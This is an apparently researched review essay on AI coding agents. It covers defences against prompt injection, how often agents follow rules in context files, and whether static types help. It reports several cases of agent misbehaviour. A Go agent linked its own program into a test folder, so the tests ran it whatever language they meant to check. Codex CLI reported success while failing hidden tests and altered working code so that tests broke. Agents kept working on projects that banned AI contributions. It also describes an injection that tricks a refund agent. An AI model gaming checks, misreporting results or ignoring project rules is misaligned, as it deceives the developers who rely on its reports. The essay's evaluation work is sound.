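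Task performance fell more with LACUNA than in the TACIT experiments. On 392 customer service tasks, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. The difference is about 55 tasks, although Zhao and colleagues describe the results as "on par". The compiler rejected 3% of the code that a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote for a shop's customer service, and 89% of what it wrote for a telephone company's. Rejected code does no damage, but an agent can't finish its task until it writes code the compiler accepts. Newer models write better code, which should reduce this loss of performance.

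AgentDojo, a collection of office, banking and travel tasks with prompt injections, allows a rough comparison of the three systems. The table combines results from both Scala papers, which took CaMeL's figures from its own paper. Each row covers about 950 attempted attacks:

| Model | System | Banking tasks solved | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
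| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 53% | 54% | 49% | 1% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 57% | 51% | 40% | 64% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LACUNA | 63% | 56% | 43% | 64% | 7 |
| o4-mini | CaMeL | 63% | 81% | 69% | 74% | 1 |
| o4-mini | TACIT | 59% | 53% | 48% | 69% | 1 |
| o4-mini | LACUNA | 66% | 56% | 50% | 71% | 1 |

With o4-mini, CaMeL solved 28 percentage points more of the workspace tasks than TACIT, although Odersky and colleagues call the two systems' success rates comparable. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL failed almost all the travel tasks, so neither system is clearly more useful. The one successful attack on TACIT was harmless. The agent booked the right hotel, but the automatic scoring counted the attack as a success because the agent quoted a review in which the attacker had recommended another hotel.

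The seven attacks that succeeded against LACUNA with Gemini 2.5 Pro point to a more serious gap in what capabilities can prevent. Zhao and colleagues explain that LACUNA can't block an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a capability its task needs. If the shop's agent may issue refunds, a customer's message could trick it into refunding an order that arrived safely, and the code for that refund would pass every type check.

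## Do AI coding agents follow written rules?

Type checks can't distinguish justified refunds from unjustified ones, so a shop whose agent issues refunds has to rely partly on written instructions. Teams also rely on written instructions when they list rules for coding agents in a context file. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), rules make up about 53% of the statements in an average project's context files, and descriptions of the project another 30%. These rules are coding conventions, so they prevent errors only if the agent follows them.

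### Instructions compared with commits

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared context files with the code that agents wrote while those files were in use. They collected 621 versions of context files from public projects and 6,541 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. They used a language model to pick out 6,552 explicit, specific instructions whose effects would show in the project's files. This includes rules about how to name methods but excludes instructions like "Run the linter", because the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran it.

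For each instruction, another model wrote ten scripts to test whether a commit complied. It also invented ten pairs of commits, each with one that followed the instruction and one that broke it. The researchers kept a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script mostly agreed with it. This gave them scripts for 4,123 instructions, of which 2,053 had at least one real commit to check:

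| Agents followed the instruction in | Instructions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every commit checked | 1,116 | 54.4% |
| Some commits | 171 | 8.3% |
| No commits | 766 | 37.3% |

The average instruction had a compliance rate of 59.8%.

Few instructions were followed in some commits and broken in others, and the small number of commits per instruction (a median of three) doesn't explain this. If agents followed every instruction at random 60% of the time, then over three commits 22% of instructions (0.6³) would always be followed, 6% (0.4³) would never be followed, and 72% would be followed only sometimes. For instructions with five or more commits, random compliance would put at least 91% in that last group, but the actual share was 13.8%. Agents' violations therefore seem to be concentrated in particular rules, so a team that checks a few rules learns little about the others.

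However, a faulty script can give the same wrong answer every time. One of the researchers read 94 of the accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71.3%) tested their instruction correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example as the rule. If a context file mentions `OrderService` to illustrate how to name classes, a script might check for that exact name and fail nearly every commit. The scripts also examined whole files instead of only the changed lines, so an agent could be marked as breaking a rule because of old code it never touched. This could happen often, since at least 18% of the dependency rules that Ghimire and Damian checked were already broken when teams wrote them down.

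Other errors make agents look more compliant than they are. About 62% of the accepted scripts reported compliance when a commit contained nothing relevant to the rule. The researchers tried to exclude such commits, but they matched commits to rules only by file type. Voria and colleagues describe their non-compliance figure of 37.3% as a minimum, but they also write that they can't tell whether the errors raise or lower it overall. The second statement seems right, and the figure may include many rules that agents did follow.

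Agents' compliance with written instructions averaged 63.6% for implementation details, 49.2% for testing and 38.2% for architecture. The architecture figure comes from only 40 instructions and doesn't differ significantly from any other category's. Only the gap between implementation and testing remained significant when the researchers excluded instructions with few commits. Copilot complied more often (66.0%) than Claude Code (52.2%) or Codex (51.2%), but the agents worked in different projects with different rules.

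Truong, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, found a similar rate in a controlled test, where agents broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. They turned 823 rules from the documentation of 12 open-source projects into automatic checks, then ran four models on 500 tasks. In one case, an agent's change to Django, a framework for building websites, passed every test but used `assertTrue` where the project requires `assertIs`. About half of the violations occurred while the agent was working, such as by running tests the wrong way, so checks on the finished code can't detect them.

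### Obedience or coincidence?

An agent may comply with a rule only because it would have written the code that way anyway. Voria and colleagues can't distinguish this from compliance caused by the rule, because they never saw what the agents would have done without the instruction.

McMillan avoided this problem by asking for a comment that no agent adds by default. Without a context file, none of 1,669 functions began with the comment. In the main conditions with a file, about 60% to 68% did. A context file can change an agent's behaviour a great deal, but the agents still missed about a third of the functions, even though the rule was about as simple as a rule can be.

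Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, estimated how models' default behaviour affects their compliance with a wider range of rules. They gave 12 models 60 coding tasks and scored compliance with each of 256 rules separately. To identify the defaults, they ran tasks without the rule, and used their own judgement where that evidence was missing. Overall compliance ranged from 72.1% to 85.9%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest. Every model did worse on rules that opposed the defaults, by an average of 5.8 percentage points.

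This comparison understates the difference because the rules that opposed the defaults account for about 52% of the verdicts in the overall score. The gap between those rules and the remaining ones is about 5.8 ÷ 0.48, or 12 points. Teams most need to write down rules that an agent wouldn't follow by default, so an agent's overall score overstates how reliably it follows the rules they most need to write.

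A model that scores 85.9% also breaks at least one rule in most tasks. Each run was scored on about 17 rules. If the best model's failures were independent, it would follow all 17 in about 8% of runs (0.859^17). If failures cluster in certain runs, this figure would be higher, but probably not high enough for a team to skip checking.

The exact percentages depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.2 helped decide 87% of the verdicts, and another model agreed with it only 62% of the time in a small comparison. The effect of defaults doesn't depend on the judge, because the gap was even larger, at 13 points, among rules that ordinary programs checked.

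### Does it matter where a rule is?

Huang and colleagues also ran a small pilot with nine older models to find out which instructions take priority. They put one rule in one place and a conflicting rule in another, then swapped them. The system prompt (standing instructions from the agent's developer), the project's context file and the user's request tied for first. Tool descriptions came next, then descriptions of skills, which are reusable procedures that an agent can load. The pilot used only four pairs of conflicting rules, and only six of the nine models individually showed this order. The results still suggest putting an important rule in the context file instead of a tool's description.

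Position inside the context file seems to matter less. McMillan varied four features of the files and found no detectable effect from any of them:

| Feature | Variations | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60%, 65%, 68%, 64% |
| Position of the rule | Five places from top to bottom | 62% to 68% |
| Number of files | One, two or four | 68%, 68%, 62% |
| Contradicting rule in another file | Absent or present | 64%, 64% |

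The evidence is strongest for length and contradictions. For position and the number of files, the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about six points.

These results conflict with common advice. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* quotes Anthropic's recommendation to keep a context file under 200 lines because longer ones "reduce adherence", and reports that 42% of the files it examined were too long. McMillan's experiment found no evidence of this effect in files of up to 500 lines. But it tested only one easily recognised rule, and length may matter more when an agent has to apply many rules at once. Anthropic also warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules. McMillan's agents did not choose arbitrarily, perhaps because one rule required a specific comment while the other gave general advice about clean code.

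### Why agents miss rules

Sometimes the agent never reads the rule. Agents load AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md automatically, but projects also keep rules in contribution guides and other documents. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents tasks in projects with rules about AI-written contributions. When the relevant rule wasn't in a file that loads automatically, the agents opened the file containing it in only 12 of 347 runs. Truong and colleagues told agents where to find the rules and asked them to look, but the agents searched in only 28.9% of runs. Collecting the rules in one local file raised compliance by an average of 8.75 points, but the agents still broke about a third of the applicable rules.

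A rule may also be too vague. Of the 14,902 statements that Voria and colleagues' model extracted from context files, 41% were not both explicit and specific enough to act on. Phrases such as "when appropriate" leave the agent to decide when a rule applies. Voria and colleagues excluded these statements, so their 59.8% figure describes only the clearer rules. Compliance with vague rules is hard to measure because reviewers may disagree about whether the agent complied.

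Even a specific rule can conflict with the task. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a one-page rules file on Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Dhuri pre-registered the test, publishing the hypotheses and method of analysis before running it. The agents worked through three-step tasks in up to 20 small web applications, and Dhuri then scored their work with tests they couldn't see. With the rules file, three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points, while Codex CLI's fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

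The cause was a rule about repeated requests. If a customer's browser sends the same payment twice, the shop should charge the customer only once. A common solution is to give each payment a unique label, called an idempotency key, so the program can recognise a repeat. Dhuri's file required such a key for any operation that a user might retry, such as a payment. The file also told agents to do exactly what each task asked. Codex CLI required a key even for operations whose tasks hadn't mentioned one. Dhuri's tests sent no key, so they failed.

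Codex CLI's interpretation was defensible, because the file also included an instruction to read ambiguous requirements as strictly as the task allowed. Its own tests passed, and in 11 of its 36 steps it reported success while its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. Those 11 steps came from only four applications, where the first mistake carried over into later steps. Each combination of agent, application and file ran only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, one of the four agents acted differently on the same sentence, whereas a compiler applies a rule the same way whoever wrote the code.

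Dhuri's test had little chance of showing that the file helped, because the agents wrote no real bugs of the kinds the test checked for, with or without the file. Dhuri also compared the file with an enforcing gate. Agents made forbidden attempts in 3 of 45 runs without the file and 2 of 45 with it, and the gate blocked them all. But an error in the run script kept the gate on in all 90 runs, so they can't show what the file would have prevented by itself.

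Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, found that two coding agents usually followed a written rule even when the existing code contradicted it. They built 40 small Python projects whose context files specified one convention while all the code used another. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the contradiction in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI also changed working code to fit the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those the change broke tests that had passed before.

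Xu and Wu explain that the agent's software presents the context file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to prioritise instructions over tool output as a defence against prompt injection. Adding one sentence to the user's context file raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The sentence told agents to follow the code when it disagreed with the documentation. It would hinder a team that is moving away from an old convention, because the agent would keep copying the old code.

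Existing code that contradicts a rule may still cause some violations. For choices about how to store money or configuration, Claude Code followed the file less than half the time. In McMillan's experiment, compliance was 45.1% on the one task that changed existing code and 71.3% on a new page of similar size. The existing functions lacked the required comment, so the agent may have imitated them, but one pair of tasks can't establish this.

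Finally, an agent can lose track of a rule during a long session. The average decline that McMillan measured varied widely by task and type of function. When agents built an analytics page, the share of component functions (those for reusable parts of a page) with the required comment fell from 98% among the first three functions to 66% among functions 4 to 15 and 14% among functions 16 to 23. The rate stayed high for functions that made whole pages and layouts, and a task that added a login system showed no steady decline. A short trial could therefore give a team too much confidence in an agent that will later work for hours.

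### Success and cost

Following the rules in a context file doesn't necessarily help an agent complete its task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen and colleagues) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written context files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Files the agents generated themselves lowered it by two points on these tasks and by half a point on 300 tasks from better-known projects, but neither change was significant. The generated files also increased the cost of running the agents by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files increased it by up to 19%.

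The files affected how the agents worked. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the extra cost. Descriptions of the project's structure didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found that context files had no measurable effect on success in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex, but couldn't rule out an effect of up to 10 to 15 points. The agents failed because they designed or connected features badly, which the information in a context file couldn't fix.

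Both experiments measured success by testing what the code does. A rule about naming or module boundaries can make a program easier to maintain without helping it pass such tests, so these results don't show that such rules are useless. They do suggest leaving out whatever the agent can learn from the code. The clearest candidates for removal are rules that a linter already enforces, which *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* found in 62% of the files it examined.

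### Do people do any better?

There seems to be no comparable human figure for the 59.8%. Voria and colleagues, Dhuri, McMillan, and Huang and colleagues measured only agents. The closest comparison comes from Ghimire and Damian, who found no significant difference in new dependency violations between commits with signs of agent involvement and other commits.

Voria and colleagues cite another comparison, by Hora and Robbes, of how often agents and other programmers use mocks, which stand in for parts of a program during testing. Agents added mocks in 36% of their commits that changed tests, compared with 26% for such commits not made by agents. These figures show a difference in habits but not whether agents follow written guidance on mocks, which Hora and Robbes checked in only a few projects.

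There is better evidence that people and agents respond to specific, timely feedback. Facebook's developers began to act on Infer's warnings once they appeared during code review. Yang and colleagues sent agents one message naming the rule they had just broken. Agents then carried out the project's required checks in 90% to 100% of runs, up from as little as 4% for one agent. The message was much less effective when complying meant giving up their work. No agent withdrew in more than 23% of runs, even after being told that the project banned AI contributions.

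Researchers could directly compare agents with people by running Voria and colleagues' scripts on human commits from the same projects, after correcting the faulty ones. They would also need to know which programmers had read the rules, since many may never have opened a file called AGENTS.md.

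## Do strict types and structure help AI write correct code?

Yang and colleagues' agents carried out a project's checks far more often after a message named the rule they had broken. A compiler sends such messages every time the agent builds the program. Software can also apply the type rules while the model is still writing, which keeps type errors out of the code. Both methods reduce type errors, but we can't infer from that how many more programs do what their users asked for.

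### Errors the agent can repair

Suppose an agent working on the shop's program adds cents to dollars. In Rust, if the two units have separate types, the compiler reports the line and the mismatched types. The agent can then add the missing conversion and recompile, though it could also silence the check. In plain Python, the addition runs without an error, and the agent notices the mistake only if a test compares the total with the right amount.

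Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, measured a single round of such repair. They tested six downloadable models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. Each model received 292 short TypeScript programs that had failed to compile, along with the compiler's message, which helps a model fix the types but doesn't describe what the program should do. The best model, Qwen2.5 32B, got 256 programs to compile, but only about 191 of those passed their tests. The smallest, Gemma 2 2B, got 98 to compile and about 34 to pass.

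Agents can revise their code many times in response to errors. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) let six older models revise their programs twice after an error, which consistently produced more correct programs. Adding a worked example to the prompt barely helped. The feedback came from running the programs as well as compiling them, so the result supports feedback in general rather than types in particular.

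A compiler also checks the code when the agent wouldn't have thought to. In *APEX-SWE*, Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) had eleven models connect business systems such as customer databases and online shops, and attributed 52% of the failures to agents not checking their work properly. An agent can't skip the type check if the program won't build without it. But many of these failures had nothing to do with types. In one, GPT-5.2 Codex wrote a script that reported three products low in stock when there were six, which a type checker wouldn't catch because both numbers have the same type.

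### Blocking a type error as the model writes

A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. At each step the model gives every token a probability of coming next, and software picks one. In type-constrained generation, a checker examines each pick before the software adds it to the program. If no continuation after that token could make the program well typed, the software sets the token's probability to zero and picks again.

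An ordinary compiler can't do this, because it judges complete programs and would reject almost any half-written one. Mündler and colleagues therefore built a checker for unfinished TypeScript. In one of their examples, the model is writing a function that decides whether a piece of text represents a whole number:

```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
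  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

`parseInt` needs text, but `num` is a number. The checker treats five possible continuations as follows:

| Continuation | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `;` | Rejected | Ends the line inside an open bracket |
| `ber` | Rejected | Makes the name `number`, which refers to no variable |
| `()` | Rejected | Calls `num`, which isn't a function |
| `, 10)` | Rejected | Gives `parseInt` a number instead of text |
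| `.toString()` | Accepted | Turns the number into text |

Without the constraint, CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, and the program didn't compile. Checking only TypeScript's grammar would have caught just the first of the four errors.

The checker has to look ahead to accept the last continuation. After `.toString`, the expression is a function, which `parseInt` doesn't accept either, but calling that function returns text. The checker allows a token if it can find a series of such steps from the expression's current type to the required type.

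Mündler and colleagues gave each model 159 short programming problems, with four attempts at each. The constraint cut the number of programs that didn't compile by about 75%, but it increased the number of correct programs by only about 3.5% on average. Qwen2.5 32B went from 79.6% correct to 81.8%. Only 17 of its 636 programs had failed to compile without the constraint, so making them all correct would have raised its score to 82.3% at most.

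Even these gains depended on a setup that favoured the constraint. The checker covers only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues let the models write freely and applied the constraint only when regenerating programs that had failed to compile. The constraint therefore could not break a program that already worked.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested the same six models with the constraint applied from the first token. In 22 of 24 comparisons, the models wrote significantly more correct programs without it. With little randomness in token selection, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

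Most of the damage came from features missing from the checker. In one program, Gemma 2 2B called a function named `isPalindrome` before defining it, which TypeScript allows but the checker doesn't support. With the constraint on, the checker blocked the name after `is`, and the model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for something else. The finished program had correct types but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated the same text until it ran out of time.

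When a compiler wrongly rejects a program, the agent can read the error and try another approach. Blocking a token gives the model no explanation and forces it to continue from text it would rarely have written. Biagiola and colleagues tested blocking tokens on TOML, a simple format for configuration files. A complete grammar checker improved correctness by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one, but removing features from the checker reduced correctness by up to 97%. These tests involved grammar rather than types, but they suggest that a team should use an incomplete checker only for second attempts, as Mündler and colleagues did.

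Type-constrained generation also needs access to the model's token probabilities, which a company using another provider's model may not have. Mündler and colleagues' unoptimised version made generation about 40% to 50% slower.

Blocking bad tokens doesn't teach a model the type system, so *TyFlow* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to build a program and the proof of its type together. For example, to write an expression of type num, a model can choose the typing rule for sums, which leaves two smaller expressions of type num to write. It then chooses a rule for each of those, and so on until the expression is complete. The software discards any choice that doesn't fit the type required at that point.

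The models in the TyFlow experiments had only 220 million and 2 billion parameters. In SuFu, a research language with few existing programs to train on, 83% of the smaller model's programs and 61% of the larger one's failed to compile without TyFlow. With it, all of them compiled, and each model solved eight more of the 58 test problems on its first attempt. In a simplified version of Java, TyFlow raised the share of problems solved from 17.9% to 23.2% for the larger model and from 10.5% to 11.9% for the smaller one. Help with types seems to matter most in languages that were rare in a model's training data. Large current models already write code in popular languages well, and would need further training to write programs in TyFlow's form.

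### What the 94% figure measures

In GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages*, Cassidy Williams cites a study by Mündler and colleagues in which 94% of compilation errors in AI-written code were type errors. Williams asks readers to imagine how much their projects would improve "if 94% of your failures went away", but the figure doesn't account for programs that compiled and still failed.

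The six models wrote 3,816 programs for the 159 problems, and their scores imply that about 1,624 were incorrect. Of those, 82% compiled but did the wrong thing. The other 292 didn't compile, so type errors accounted for at most 18% of the failures.

Some of the type errors weren't bugs either. Gemma 2 9B wrote a program that starts with an empty list and adds items to it. TypeScript inferred that the list could never contain anything, so it rejected the line that added an item, although the same line works in JavaScript. Mündler and colleagues describe this as a known limitation of the compiler that confuses even experts. Writing out the list's type removes the error without changing what the program does.

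A count of type errors also can't show how many the agent would have found anyway by running the program. To learn whether types prevent bugs, researchers have to compare finished programs written with and without them.

### Typed and untyped languages compared

Endoh, in *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, describes such a comparison from March 2026, in which Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a small version of Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. It wrote a first version with four commands and then added four more. Endoh repeated this 20 times in each of 13 languages, and also in Python and Ruby with a type checker added, for 600 runs in total. The average time, cost and final length for some of them were:

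| Language | Type checking | Time | Cost | Lines of code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruby | At run time | 73 s | $0.36 | 219 |
| Ruby with Steep | Before running | 187 s | $0.84 | 304 |
| Python | At run time | 75 s | $0.38 | 235 |
| Python with mypy | Before running | 125 s | $0.57 | 326 |
| JavaScript | At run time | 81 s | $0.39 | 248 |
| TypeScript | Before running | 133 s | $0.62 | 310 |
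| Go | Before running | 102 s | $0.50 | 324 |
| Rust | Before running | 114 s | $0.54 | 303 |
| Lua | At run time | 144 s | $0.58 | 398 |
| Haskell | Before running | 174 s | $0.74 | 224 |

Ruby, Python and JavaScript were the fastest and cheapest. Lua, Perl and Scheme also check types only at run time, but they were slower. Lua took longer than Go or Rust, and Perl and Scheme took about 130 seconds each. Endoh suggests that models write Python, Ruby and JavaScript so efficiently partly because their training data contains so much code in those languages.

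The better evidence comes from adding a type checker to the same language. Across the two phases of the task, the agent took 1.6 to 1.7 times as long when mypy was added to Python, and 2.0 to 3.2 times as long when Steep was added to Ruby. It had more to write, and it went back and forth with the checker. The first version took an average of six exchanges between the model and its tools in plain Ruby, and 20 with Steep. The difference in cost was small, at 19 cents per program for mypy.

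Endoh's experiment can't show whether types improved the programs, because 597 of the 600 runs passed all their tests. Endoh, who helps develop Ruby, acknowledges possible bias and agrees that types may be useful in larger projects.

All three failures were in statically typed languages, two in Rust and one in Haskell, but the Rust failures came from a mistake in the tests. One test looked for the finished program in a folder that didn't contain it. The first agent to work in Go got round this by putting a link to its own program there, and from then on the test ran that Go program whatever language it was supposed to be testing. The Rust programs passed when tested properly. Endoh had wondered whether difficult features such as Rust's ownership rules were to blame for the failures, and had taken one Rust agent's complaint that "the tests are wrong" to be a hallucination.

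Two larger tasks with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced no clear winner between static and dynamic languages. In the first, the agent wrote a decoder for zstd, a compression format, from the published specification without seeing the tests. At a medium effort setting, programs in the popular dynamic languages tended to cost less to generate and were more often correct. At the highest setting, the results were mixed, and a couple of static languages did best. In the second task, the agent wrote a version of Pandoc, a document converter, and neither kind of language had a consistent advantage.

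Less common languages usually did worse on both tasks, often for specific reasons. Of the 40 medium-effort zstd decoders in Clojure, a dynamic language, 36 failed tests because the agent used a conversion function that throws an error for byte values above 127. With only two tasks, a single quirk like this can determine a language's rank.

Nogueira and colleagues' results don't split neatly between static and dynamic typing either. The models they tested did better in Python, C++ and Java than in C and Rust, and the small models did worst in Rust. A team choosing a language for agents probably gains more from one that models write well than from static or dynamic typing itself.

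### Prescribing the structure

Teams also tell agents how to organise a program. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, had agents build the same blogging service many times while fixing more and more of its structure. Every version had to offer the same 19 operations, such as posting an article or a comment, and underwent the same 291 checks of its responses. At the loosest level, the task specified only the web framework, the library that handles requests. Stricter levels added up to three requirements:

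- four layers of code, with dependencies allowed in only one direction
- a particular database, either PostgreSQL or SQLite
- a particular library for accessing the database

Eight combinations of a model and agent software passed more than half of the checks at the loosest level. They used GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next. Their average score was 30 percentage points lower with all three requirements. The score of Qwen3-235B, an older general-purpose model, fell from under 30% to almost zero.

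How far scores fell is uncertain for individual models. GPT-5.2 scored 78%, 49%, 27% and 48% as the requirements accumulated, with only 12 runs at each level. Comparing tasks that differed in a single requirement is more informative. Prescribing PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19 points on average, prescribing SQLite by 14 and prescribing the layers by 9. Prescribing the access library had no detectable effect.

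Requiring a database adds work as well as constraining the program's structure. When the task doesn't require one, an agent can keep the articles and comments in memory and avoid writing database queries. In the failed programs that Dente and colleagues examined, bad queries and errors in using the database were the leading causes of faulty behaviour.

The agents mostly obeyed the structural rules. Dente and colleagues gave a program a score of zero if an automatic check found that it broke a rule, but without this penalty scores would still have fallen by an average of 28 points instead of 30. The typical failed program had the required structure but returned the wrong data.

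The experiment therefore measures how hard it is to write a working program that meets structural demands. It doesn't show that enforcing those demands does harm, because it didn't compare agents whose violations were blocked automatically with agents that only read the rules. It also didn't measure whether the layered programs were easier to change later, and it didn't test static types, since every program was in Python or JavaScript.

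OpenAI and the other developers have since released stronger models. In *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra built whole command-line programs that passed 92% and 93% of the reference tests. The models were free to choose the programs' structure, so it is unclear whether their scores would fall as much under Dente and colleagues' requirements.

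### Can an agent's own tests replace types?

If agents wrote thorough tests, a type checker might add little. Egashira and colleagues measured how thorough agents' tests are, using 165 open-source programs written mainly in Rust, Go, C and C++. For each program, an agent wrote tests from a detailed specification. The researchers then ran those tests on an average of 74 altered copies of the program, each with a planted fault that broke one requirement.

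| Model | Planted faults caught | Tests that were valid | Cost per program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | $0.03 |

Nearly all of the best agents' tests were valid, meaning that the correct program passes them, but they left out many situations. For example, the specification of ast-grep, a code-searching tool, lets users name several files at once. One altered copy of the tool ignored the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol missed the fault because its tests only named one file, while Claude Opus 5 tested two and caught it. The combined tests of Opus, Sol and Gemini caught only 59% of the faults.

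Unclear specifications don't explain the gaps. When Sol could also run the correct program while writing its tests, its score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. The specifications were unusually good, and replacing them with the developers' own documentation on 30 programs reduced Sol's score from 25.5% to 4.0%.

However, the planted faults were harder to find than most real ones. Egashira and colleagues designed each to affect as little else as possible, and 73% of them caused only one reference test to fail, out of a median of 679. An agent's tests would probably catch a larger share of its own mistakes, except where it misunderstood the specification when writing both the code and the tests.

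Every altered copy compiled, so the compiler had accepted all of these faults. Types therefore can't replace tests. Whether tests can replace types is harder to answer, because the experiment doesn't show how many type errors the agents' tests would have caught in an untyped language. Type errors that crash the program are easier to detect than a file that is silently ignored. But a test can't expose a type error in a situation it doesn't cover, and the agents left many situations untested.

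The benefit of a type checker depends on how many type errors the tests would catch anyway. As a rough example, suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, of which 18 are type errors, and its tests catch 55.5% of the other 82. With a type checker that catches all 18 type errors, about 36 mistakes remain. Without one, about 38 remain if the tests catch 90% of the type errors, and about 44 if they catch only 55.5%. The type checker therefore reduces the remaining mistakes by between 5% and 18%. That could easily justify 19 cents, but a comparison of a few programs would probably miss it.

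### Months of changes

These experiments all end soon after the agent finishes writing, but types and structure should matter most later, when somebody changes unfamiliar code. An agent is in this position at the start of nearly every session, because it doesn't remember writing the program. Types could help it more than they help a programmer who knows the code, since the agent can see what a function accepts and returns without reading the whole function. But agents may read code so quickly that this hardly matters.

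Among the language comparisons, only Endoh's second phase had agents extend a finished program, which they had written minutes earlier. In that phase, the relative cost of Steep fell, but that of mypy rose slightly. Dente and colleagues also gave agents 20 tasks in existing programs with layers and a database. GPT-5.2 completed about half of the tasks, but the study had no unstructured version of the same programs for comparison.

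Records from real projects don't yet show whether strict types help AI write correct code. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) followed one developer's work with agents on a company's software for 56 days. Repairs made up 45.9% of commits while the developer used Claude Opus and 74.9% with GLM, a model running on the company's own hardware. The study compared models rather than languages, but the share of repair commits could also show whether typed code needs fewer repairs, if the same people label the repairs in the typed and untyped versions.

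A direct test would use two copies of one large program, one with static types and one without. The same agent would make several hundred changes to each copy, with a new session for every change, while researchers recorded the cost and counted the features that stopped working. They could test enforced module boundaries the same way, by leaving the import checker on in one copy and giving the agent only the written rules in the other.

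## What happens where a check can be switched off?

When a compiler rejects an agent's code, the agent can correct the mistake or silence the check. Rust has `unsafe`, TypeScript has `any`, and most linters let a comment disable checking for a line. Wherever the check is silenced, the rule becomes a convention again, because it holds only if whoever wrote the exception was right.

### Why languages need a way out

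Rust's ownership rules reject some programs that people need. In a doubly linked list, each item refers to the one before it and the one after it, so the program can reach every item by two routes. *Safe Systems Programming in Rust* explains that building such a list requires changing data reachable by more than one route, which the basic rules forbid. Locks have a similar problem, because several threads share a lock and each must be able to change the data the lock protects.

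A more elaborate type system could accept some of this code. But *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) suggests that earlier research languages failed to catch on because they either banned code that programmers wanted to write or made them supply proofs. Rust keeps its rules simple and lets libraries go beyond them inside `unsafe` blocks. Programs also need `unsafe` to control hardware and to call C code, which the Rust compiler never checks. Vander Stoep therefore considers a complete ban on `unsafe` unworkable in an operating system.

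An `unsafe` block permits only a few extra operations, such as calling functions marked `unsafe` and using raw pointers, which are memory addresses that carry no information about ownership. Yet of the 69 MISRA guidelines for C++ that are still relevant to Rust, programmers can break 36 only in unsafe code, according to *MISRust* (2026).

### A mistake that surfaces somewhere else

The Rust library emap stores items in numbered slots, and its `keys` function lists the slots in use. To find out whether a slot was full, the library ran a line like this:

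```rust
let item = unsafe { ptr::read(slot) };
```

`ptr::read` copies the bytes of whatever is in the slot. If the slot holds a piece of text, the copy contains the same memory address as the original, so the text now has two owners. When `item` goes out of scope, Rust frees the text, but the map still has its address. Somebody using the library could then write:

```rust
map.insert(0, String::from("hello"));
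let _ = map.keys().next();              // frees "hello"
println!("{}", map.get(0).unwrap());    // reads freed memory
```

These three lines contain no `unsafe`, and the compiler accepts them. *UnsafeChecker* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the bug in the emap library with a static analyser. The paper calls a library sound if no safe code can use it to cause this kind of error, so emap was unsound.

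*A Mixed-Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (2024) describes earlier work by Qin and colleagues, who examined 170 bugs and vulnerabilities in Rust projects. The memory errors usually appeared in safe code, but mistakes in unsafe code elsewhere had caused them.

### How common unsafe code is

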